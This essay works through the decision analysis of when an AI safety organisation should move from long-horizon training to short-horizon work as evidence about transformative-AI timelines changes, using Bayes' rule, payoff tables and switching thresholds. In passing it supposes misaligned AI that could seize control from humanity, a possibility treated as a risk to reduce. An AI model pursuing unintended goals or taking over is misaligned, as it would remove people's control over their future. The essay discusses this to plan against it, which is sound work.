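# Deciding when to switch AI safety strategy as evidence about timelines comes in

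## The decision and the terms needed to state it

AI safety organisations try to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. Some of their work produces results within a year or two, some only after a decade, and the best mix depends on how soon AI drastically changes the world. Nobody knows when that will happen, and estimates change as new AI systems come out. An organisation loses something each time it changes strategy to match new estimates.

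Suppose an organisation of 20 people trains AI safety researchers. Most of the good its students will do is years away, after they have found jobs and begun to run their own projects. Then a new generation of AI models does things the staff had not expected for years. At the next meeting, someone proposes closing the courses and moving all 20 people to work that could matter within two years, such as preparing safety measures that AI companies could deploy immediately. Should the organisation do it? The organisation and the figures given for it below are invented.

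Current advice on this question conflicts. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wrote that most nontechnical people in AI safety were not following plans likely to pay off within six to twelve months. He thought they should probably turn to pressing AI companies or governments for a pause or a sharp slowdown. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests instead that people who work on that transition are probably underrating projects that need five years or more.

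### Transformative AI, timelines and strategies

*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. *Broad Timelines* gives some rough markers, including AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. This threshold matters for planning because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it. Events will probably disrupt any plan that would produce results later.

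A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. In conversation, people reduce it to a single year, which hides much of the information in it. The essay's example is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. He has since moved his dates earlier, but the distribution's shape is typical, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail to the right.

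The 20-person organisation needs to divide the distribution into only two parts. Timelines are *short* if transformative AI arrives within four years, and *long* if it arrives later. Four years is enough time for work that could matter within two, but rather little time for someone who starts training today to become influential. The division loses information, because arrival in five years and arrival in fifty both count as long, even though a training programme would achieve far more in fifty. But it reduces the whole distribution to one number, the probability that timelines are short.

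A *short-horizon strategy* is work that produces benefits within a few years, such as preparing safety measures for AI developers to deploy. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on the same subject, gives the example of writing detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. A *long-horizon strategy* is work that produces benefits only after many years, such as training students or founding a research field. Founding a field can be slow but have large results, as AI governance shows. Ten years before writing *Broad Timelines*, its author had to ask what "AI governance" meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want their help.

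The two kinds of strategy overlap. Research aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if there turns out to be more time. The organisation can also divide its effort between strategies. *Reweighting* changes each strategy's share without abandoning either, while a *switch*, the subject of the staff meeting, moves all or nearly all of the organisation's effort from one strategy to another.

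### What makes the decision hard

The staff cannot observe whether timelines are short, which is the fact they most need. The date is not settled yet, because governments or companies could still slow AI development down. A group of 20 has next to no influence over that, so the example treats the date as fixed but unknown. The possibility of a slowdown still matters when the staff read other people's forecasts. Many forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the probability they give for short timelines is higher than the one the organisation should plan with.

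The evidence the staff observe is noisy, meaning that the same observation could turn up whichever answer is true. A jump in capabilities is more likely on the way to early transformative AI, but jumps also happen on the way to a plateau. Even careful measurement leaves a lot of uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic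 in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

A wrong guess about timelines does harm in either direction, and one error may do more harm than the other. The organisation could close its courses when timelines are long, leaving the field with fewer researchers, or keep teaching when timelines are short, so that its students are ready too late.

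Changing strategy also disrupts the organisation's work, whether timelines turn out to be short or long. Without that disruption, the staff could simply follow the latest estimate. For example, Jurkovic's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people in all areas, was 2027 when he wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, and in a November edit to the same post he moved it back to about the end of 2027. An organisation that followed each revision would have changed strategy twice in nine months.

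### Probability, expected value and the threshold

To see the arithmetic behind such decisions, suppose a school plans an outdoor fair at a time of year when one day in five is wet. Before anyone looks at a forecast, the probability of rain is 20%. This is the *prior* probability, which is the probability assigned before a given piece of evidence comes in.

The evening before the fair, the forecast is for rain. The school knows the forecaster's record: a forecast of rain came before 80% of the days that turned out wet, but also before 20% of the days that turned out dry. Now picture 100 such days. Twenty are wet, and 16 of those had a forecast of rain. Eighty are dry, and 16 of those had one too. Rain therefore follows 16 of the 32 forecasts of rain, and the probability of a wet fair is now 50%. This is the *posterior* probability, the one held after the evidence. Bayes' rule puts the same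 count into a formula:

P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5

The vertical bar means "given". When a forecaster who is right four times in five predicts rain, the school's odds of rain rise only to even. Dry days are so much more common than rainy ones that false predictions of rain are as frequent as correct ones.

Whether 50% is enough to act on depends on the costs. Hiring a tent costs £1,000 and prevents the £4,000 loss the school would otherwise take on a wet day. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If the probability of a wet day is 20%, going without the tent costs £800 on average, which is less than the hire fee, so the school should not hire it. At 50%, going without costs £2,000 on average, so the tent is worth hiring. The two choices have the same expected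 value when 4,000 × p = 1,000, where p is the probability of a wet day, which gives p = 25%. This probability is the *decision threshold*, and the school should hire the tent only if a wet day is more likely than that.

Suppose also that the stalls already stand on the open field, and moving them under cover costs £600. The tent now has to save £1,600 on average to be worth hiring, so the threshold rises to a 40% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% should hire the tent in the first case but not in the second, even though their belief about the weather is the same.

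For the training organisation, rain stands for short timelines, the forecast for the jump in capabilities, the tent for the new work and the stalls for the cost of the change. The school based its probability only on the forecaster's record and its threshold only on the costs. Keeping probability and threshold separate also helps at a staff meeting. Two colleagues may disagree about switching because one expects transformative AI sooner, or because one thinks the training is worth more, and different evidence would settle each dispute.

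The organisation has less evidence than a weather forecaster, who can check against thousands of past days. There is no record of how often a given jump in capabilities came shortly before transformative AI, so someone has to estimate the equivalents of the 80% and the 20% by judgement.

*Broad Timelines* uses an expected value of this kind to decide whether to write a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and the author puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless in that case, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be, and writing it may well still be the best option. Under Jurkovic's median for superintelligence, perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down, the figure falls to less than half. Much of the conflict between the two pieces of advice comes from this difference in timelines.

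### Capabilities and forecasts in December 2026

By late 2026 AI models were improving very fast at work whose results a computer can check, especially coding and mathematics, but they were weaker at work that calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR tested models on designing new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

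METR's assessment of Anthropic changed many minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published two weeks later, call it the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects it by 2030.

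Other informed people give much later dates. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on AI forecasts, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's strict definition required AI to outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered in April and May, half a year before METR's assessment, so differences in definitions and dates may explain some of the gap.

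That explanation does not cover the discussion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, because both guests had the autumn's evidence available. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mostly about a feedback loop. If AI systems can keep finding better ways to build AI with a fixed stock of computing power and data, each improvement speeds up the next, and years of progress might happen in months. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that the loop would run that far before it stops.

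Patel reports that neither man considers this a huge difference, since the world needs a sensible plan on either figure. That seems right about the world, but it may not help the training organisation at all. If its threshold for switching is, say, 30%, it would keep teaching on Erdil's figure and stop on Kokotajlo's.

The tools for setting such a threshold come from outside AI safety. Statistics supplies Bayes' rule and tests for telling a real change from chance. Economists worked out how to value a choice with uncertain results, and how much it is worth paying for information before making one. Finance supplies the theory of real options, which values the right to delay an investment that is hard to undo, such as opening a mine while the price of copper is still changing. A mining company can check the copper price every day, but there is no comparable measure for the arrival of transformative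 AI, which may be one reason why few published models apply these tools to AI safety strategy.

Forethought's research note on short timelines comes fairly close, though it describes itself as rough. It divides the problem into the probability of each timeline and the *leverage* available under it, which is the expected impact of a unit of effort if that timeline is correct. It estimates only the leverage.

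## Estimating what each strategy is worth under each timeline

Before the training organisation can decide whether to close its courses, its staff need to know how much good each strategy would do if timelines are short, and how much if they are long. A *payoff table* has a row for each strategy and a column for each timeline. These are the example's invented figures, in arbitrary points:

| Strategy | Timelines short | Timelines long |
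|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon: keep training researchers | 20 | 100 |
| Short-horizon: prepare safety measures for AI companies | 80 | 60 |

Both strategies use the same 20 people, so the entries measure how much each strategy achieves with them. Training is worth 100 points if timelines are long, because students have time to become established researchers. It is worth only 20 if timelines are short, because only a few students do useful work quickly. The value of the short-horizon strategy varies less, because some of the safety measures and the skills of the people who built them stay useful even if timelines are long.

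None of the four entries depends on how likely short timelines are. That probability, p, comes in when the staff calculate expected values:

Training: 20p + 100(1 − p)

Short-horizon work: 80p + 60(1 − p)

If the staff set p at 20%, close to Erdil's figure in the debate that Patel published, training is worth 84 points and short-horizon work 64. Raising p to 50%, which is below Kokotajlo's figure, makes short-horizon work the better strategy, at 70 points to training's 60, without changing any entry in the table.

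### Where the entries could come from

An organisation could fill in the table by estimating how much useful work each strategy produces and then judging how much that work matters. Suppose the staff count researcher-years, meaning years of competent safety research done before transformative AI arrives that would not have happened without the organisation. From the careers of past students, they estimate that training would add 100 researcher-years if timelines are long and 10 if they are short. Short-horizon work by the staff would add 40 if timelines are short, about two years for each person. If timelines are long, they count only 60, because much of what they build for today's systems would go out of date.

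The staff then judge that a researcher-year is worth twice as much if timelines are short, because fewer people would be working on the problem. They calculate the figures in the table by counting each researcher-year as 1 point in the long column and 2 points in the short column.

The organisation can check some of these inputs. It knows how many former students work in AI safety and how long they took to get there. It can also ask them whether they would have entered the field anyway, though people are not very good at judging that. The doubling is a guess that strongly affects the result. Without it, the short column would read 10 and 40, and the organisation should keep teaching even if short and long timelines were equally likely.

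For the same reason, the staff should not score each column separately, for instance by giving the better strategy 100 in both. That would turn the 20 and 80 in the short column into 25 and 100, inflating both by a quarter.

The entries in the long column are averages over many arrival dates, so they can change while p stays the same. If new evidence makes 2032 more likely and 2060 less likely, the 100 for training should fall.

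### Forethought's three scenarios

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill quantify part of this problem. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the example's terms, 2027 is a short timeline, and 2035 and 2045 are long ones.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI. Capabilities then rise fast, mostly through better software. The world still looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreement on such AI. The AI safety community is fairly rich but cannot spend most of its money in time. By 2035, there is a substantial chance that China leads, and governments have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community has had about twenty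 more years to build up money and understanding. Taylor and MacAskill expect that the later automation comes, the more slowly capabilities will rise afterwards, which gives institutions more time to respond.

They then separate two ways of doing good. People can reduce the risk of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, or they can improve the future that follows if humanity avoids takeover, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups. Each has a value that is the product of two factors:

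Value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future without takeover

Value of improving the future = increase in that value × probability of avoiding takeover

Arguments about leverage usually consider only how much someone can reduce the risk. But preventing a takeover achieves much less if a handful of people then seize power anyway. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes that the outcomes in the rows above it went well:

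| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
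| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals, with about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. The corresponding figures for the United States are 85% and 22%. The combined risk is about 24%, so the table shows a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. The last row covers societies that lock in their values too early, or groups with different values that fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

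Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines, and 55–90% more than on 2045 timelines. The comparison with 2045 contains small arithmetic errors. The note gives products of 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill, but their probabilities multiply to 0.16 and 0.042. After correcting these, 2035 is still ahead of 2045, by about 60–75%, so the ranking doesn't change.

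Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation comes in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, that cut is worth 0.01 × 0.068 = 0.00068, on a scale where a near-best future counts as 1. If automation comes in 2027, the future is worth only 0.044, so they would need to cut risk by 0.00068 / 0.044, or about 1.5 percentage points, to add the same value. On Taylor's figures, they would need to cut it by about 1.3 points. If they could cut risk by more than 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline, they would have more leverage there on either set of figures.

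This test leaves out probability, which anyone acting on the result has to take into account. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 needs a cut of 3 points on 2027 timelines to favour them, while someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely needs a cut of only 0.75 points.

The 1.5 is uncertain because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the last row. They had expected longer timelines to come out best, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 on top. They care more about including the value of the future in the calculation than about their figures for it, and that seems the right way to read the note.

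For work on improving the future, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on long timelines, around 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare and AI capabilities rise more slowly, so an improvement is more likely to matter. It is unclear whether people could also achieve larger improvements, because the safety community would understand the problems better by then but would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects. The 100 in the training organisation's table therefore depends partly on what its students go on to work on.

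### Why funders and direct workers get different answers

An experienced researcher who can start today may well be able to cut takeover risk by 50% more on 2027 timelines than on 2035 ones. Skilled people are the scarce resource when time is short, because nobody can train many more quickly enough. Forethought therefore finds it plausible that these researchers, and similarly experienced policymakers, should focus on shorter timelines.

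Funders, by contrast, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new projects take time to grow. On 2035 timelines they could expand their grants gradually, and they might also have a long period when they could pay for research by AIs that are as capable as human researchers and still under human control. Their resources could also grow by then. The effective altruism community, which overlaps with the AI safety community, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six. The note therefore recommends that funders focus on 2035 timelines.

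The growth is less secure than it looks, because much of the money is tied to AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how exposed safety funding is to a crash in which AI companies lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. Such a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly than investors had hoped. A funder who holds AI shares could therefore have less money in the scenarios where there is more time to spend it. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this loss might not matter, because funding would be worth much less after a crash, but it would be worth more if Forethought is right about funders.

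The training organisation resembles a direct worker, but its staff are teachers who may have little experience of preparing safety measures for AI companies. The 80 in their table therefore has to be an estimate of what these 20 people could do. An experienced team inside an AI company would probably have a higher figure.

### Other reasons to favour short or long timelines

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists arguments on each side without putting numbers on them. One argument for prioritizing short timelines is that if timelines are short, fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety, so each contributes more. This is the reason for the doubling in the example. Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad Timelines*, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that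 pay off within a year or two. Delaney adds that people can predict near-term AI development better, and that it is easier to move from short-horizon to long-horizon work than the other way round.

One argument for focusing on long timelines is career capital, since many people in AI safety are junior and will have more influence later. Another is what Delaney calls serial dependencies. Some international agreements need many steps in sequence, and movements grow by compounding, so extra people cannot do all the work at the end. Training has the same problem, so it scores only 20 in the short column. Delaney also thinks the best futures may need more time to prepare for but notes, as Forethought does, that autocracies may have more influence over AI if it arrives later.

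Two more of Delaney's arguments depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is overall. If they think catastrophe is unlikely, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually short timelines, so they should work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should instead work where success is still achievable, which may mean long timelines.

Both conclusions can follow from the same model, a logistic curve, in which the chance of success P rises with effort in an S shape. A little extra effort then raises P by an amount proportional to P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when P is near 0% or 100%. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that short timelines are more dangerous. The optimist puts the chance of success at 80% on short timelines and 98% on long ones, which makes P × (1 − P) 0.16 and 0.02. Extra effort then achieves eight times as much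 on short timelines, so the optimist would focus on those. The pessimist puts the chances at 5% and 30%, which gives about 0.05 and 0.21, and would focus on long timelines because extra effort achieves over four times as much there.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, leans toward pessimism about short timelines. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and he wants more time. But he also rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. So on his view, a strategy needs to have reasonable value under both short and longer timelines.

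Delaney's arguments about predictability and political tractability are the easiest to dispute, because the events of 2026 bear on both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The people who underestimated it most were the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly.

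That looks less bad for predictability given Todd's own forecast. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress that he expected to keep working through 2028. They have so far, though capabilities have improved faster than he expected. For someone preparing safety measures, knowing how companies will build the next systems may matter more than knowing the month they will arrive. Nobody can score forecasts for 2035 yet, but it would be surprising if they turned out to be more accurate.

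Delaney argues that policy work may have better chances on longer timelines if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that a political fund launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that funds supporting AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. But campaign money doesn't ensure that a law will pass, and Jurkovic recommends lobbying Congress or the administration only if a major incident happens first. He sets no such condition for pressing AI companies or lobbying the state of California. Delaney's argument therefore still has some force for federal policy, but people who expect short timelines can focus on companies or California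 instead.

Overall, Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Delaney bases this figure on judgement rather than calculation. Delaney also thinks people with the same timelines should specialise differently, with staff at leading AI companies focusing on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

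Neither Forethought nor Delaney seems to have published a revised estimate of leverage since METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) covers related questions, including spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, but it came out in October, before the assessment. The assessment mainly changes the probability of short timelines, so it gives Forethought and Delaney little reason to revise their estimates.

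Leverage also changes as time passes. The 2027 scenario left up to 23 months for work when the note came out, and about 13 by early December. If the training organisation's staff needed six months to learn the new work, switching in January would have taken about a quarter of the available time, and switching now would take nearly half.

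## Comparing the cost of switching too early with the cost of switching too late

If the training organisation closes its courses and timelines turn out to be long, it gets 60 points instead of the 100 it could have had, so its *early-switch loss* is 40. If it keeps teaching and timelines turn out to be short, it gets 20 points instead of 80, so its *late-switch loss* is 60.

With probability p of short timelines, continuing to teach loses 60p points on average, and switching loses 40(1 − p). The staff should switch when teaching loses more:

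60p > 40(1 − p)

p > 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40

For any pair of losses, the rule is:

Threshold = early-switch loss / (early-switch loss + late-switch loss)

At a 40% probability of transformative AI within four years, both strategies have an expected value of 68 points. The rule ignores the resources used in switching, and counting them would raise the threshold. Erdil's 10–20% is below 40% and Kokotajlo's figure is above it, but neither forecast was about transformative AI within four years.

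Now suppose the safety measures would do more good than the staff first thought, so that short-horizon work is worth 180 points if timelines are short. The late-switch loss rises to 160, and the threshold falls to 40 / 200 = 0.20. Someone who puts the probability of short timelines at 25% should then switch, because continuing to teach would lose 0.25 × 160 = 40 points on average, while switching would lose 0.75 × 40 = 30. Switching is the right decision even though, by their own estimate, there is a 75% chance that keeping the courses open would have turned out better.

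### The argument for leaning early

Some people think the early-switch loss is smaller than a table like this suggests, because an organisation that moves early can change its mind. Their argument has four premises:

1. If timelines are short, useful work has to start now, because later it will be impossible.
2. If timelines are long, the work that suits them can start later at little cost.
3. An organisation that moved early will still be able to move back.
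4. It will notice when it should move back, and will do so.

The losses of 40 and 60 are based on the organisation keeping to one strategy throughout. If switching back would recover half of the early-switch loss, that loss falls to 20 and the threshold to 20 / 80 = 0.25. But an organisation that switches late may also recover some of its loss. If it recovered half, the losses would be 20 and 30, and the threshold would be 0.40 again. So the possibility of recovery lowers the threshold only if an organisation can recover a larger share of its loss after switching early than after switching late.

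There are good reasons to think useful work has to start now if timelines are short. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people will probably stay uncertain about the date until transformative AI is almost here, when little except "knee-jerk responses" will be possible. Staff who need six months to learn new work could easily start too late. But an early start can fail too. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody has a plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well, moving now might achieve little more on that timeline than teaching would. The loss from switching late depends on how much good an early switch would have done, so it can be small even if the outcome is terrible.

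AI might also help late starters. Once an AI system can do a job, an organisation can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without recruiting anyone. But on 2027 timelines, Forethought expects there to be little time to use this labour before superintelligence arrives. AI labour therefore mostly helps people who postpone long-horizon work, which makes it more plausible that such work can wait.

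A late start can matter a lot for a project that grows as fast as the effective altruism community, which grows by 10–25% a year. A project that grows by 10% a year and starts four years late will be 32% smaller on any later date than if it had started on time. At 25% a year, it will be 59% smaller. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since.

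Other work needs steps in a fixed order. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who can use those posts to reach more influential ones. Extra money in 2034 could not make up for the eight years of experience a candidate had missed. Ord nearly made this kind of mistake when he doubted whether to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He did have time, and many people now working on those risks tell him that the book inspired them to do so. A search for long projects that succeeded will only turn up successes, but the book shows that the loss from switching too early can be large and hard to see, since nobody would have known what was missing if Ord had not written it.

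Switching back can be especially hard for a training organisation. If it closes its courses for four years, its best teachers will find other jobs and would-be applicants will choose other careers. Some of the missing students would have taught others. A research project that stops can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. Radiology illustrates the risk of giving up on training too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as missed a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Hinton had advised people to stop training them. Training a radiologist takes about ten years, counting medical school, so hospitals that followed this advice would have been short of radiologists long after they noticed the error.

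Finally, an organisation that switches too early may never switch back. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, guessed that in 2028 people would admit timelines were a little longer than they had thought, while still insisting that AGI was just around the corner. Valentine proposed agreeing in advance that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as in June 2025, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. After the progress of 2026, that condition looks unlikely to be met. But the proposal is still useful to anyone who switches early, because it is easier to agree on when to reconsider before switching than after years of assuming that time is short.

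The argument for erring towards an early switch is therefore stronger for organisations that can easily resume their old work. A policy researcher who puts a slow project aside for a year can probably pick it up again. The training organisation's staff doubt that they could rebuild their courses quickly, so they leave the loss from switching too early at 40.

### What a false alarm costs

People who act on short timelines often explain their reasons in public. If transformative AI doesn't arrive when they expected, they may lose credibility that they will need later. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", and that the damage can spread from the person who named it to their whole community.

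Warnings can go unheeded even if every one is reasonable. A comment on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, imagines a shepherd who loses 100 times as much from a wolf attack as from a false alarm, while the ratio for the neighbours is only about 10. By the threshold formula, the shepherd should call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1/101, or about 1%, but the neighbours should come only if it is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the chance is 5% each time, the shepherd should call and the neighbours should stay at home, so nobody will come on the day there is a wolf. Another commenter replies that people who report their beliefs accurately have little to fear, because listeners can check how often they were right. This check works less well for transformative AI, because it arrives only once.

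Critics of AI safety have already called several warnings false alarms. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had expected a big step toward AGI. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He argued that doomers, people who warn of an AI catastrophe, had expected one model to race ahead of the others, but that the leading models were performing about equally well. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews with AI safety researchers and advocates.

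More criticism followed when Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened their timelines. In April 2025 they had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They meant it as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction. TechCentral.ie reported that their later forecasts moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the scenario from the start, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its whole national policy on an idea with no sound analysis behind it.

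These verdicts, made before 2027 began, now look premature. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat. In November, Lifland and colleagues returned their forecasts to 2027. They calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

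Lists of missed predictions can also make false alarms look more common than they are. Of the five predictions AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, four were too early, but the site picks the loudest predictions. Most of the forecasts Todd scored were too slow. He also cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054, but Todd says AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

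It is unclear how much influence AI safety advocates have lost because of missed dates. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, before *AI 2027* or GPT-5 came out. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he attacked AI warnings in September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. No deadline had just passed. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. At least some of this hostility would exist if nobody had ever named a year, and that part should not be counted against switching early. California also passed the first major American AI safety law in the autumn of 2025, shortly after Sacks and Krishnan declared the alarm false.

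A mistaken warning can do harm in the opposite way, if governments believe it. Lawfare's critique of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts argues that states expecting superintelligence within three years could justify almost anything to get there first. They might nationalise AI companies or shut out foreign researchers, which would make it harder to develop the safety methods everyone needs. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus suggests that talk of imminent AGI may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, was so aggressive when Anthropic refused to let it use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. This is speculation about one man's motives, but Lawfare seems right that people who expect a crisis soon will accept measures they would otherwise reject.

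The training organisation can change its work without making a public prediction. The staff might instead announce that they are closing their courses because transformative AI is about to arrive. If they think they would lose another 10 points of future influence by being wrong, their early-switch loss rises to 50 and the threshold rises to 50 / 110, or about 0.45. They could probably avoid most of this extra loss by publishing their probability and saying clearly that timelines may well be long.

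A false alarm can also lead people to wrongly dismiss later warnings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander admits that repeated early warnings about a president's mental decline gave him a false sense of security. He should have stayed alert because the danger was growing. Likewise, if AI capabilities keep rising, a warning that came five years too early would be a poor reason to ignore the next one.

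### Gradual losses and deadlines

Suppose the staff have 24 months in which short-horizon work could matter, and the late-switch loss of 60 points builds up evenly over that time. Each month of delay then adds 2.5 points to the loss if timelines are short. After 12 months, switching could save only 30 points. If the early-switch loss is still 40, the threshold for switching has risen from 0.40 to 40 / 70, or about 0.57. Staff who have waited a year therefore need to be more confident in short timelines than they did at the start, because they have less to gain from switching.

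Now suppose that 30 of the 60 points depend on a single event, such as an AI company choosing its safety measures in month 12, and that the other 30 can wait until month 24. Delay loses no points before month 12, so the threshold stays at 0.40 until then, when it jumps to 0.57. The staff can collect evidence before deciding, but if they need six months to learn the work, they have to decide by month 6.

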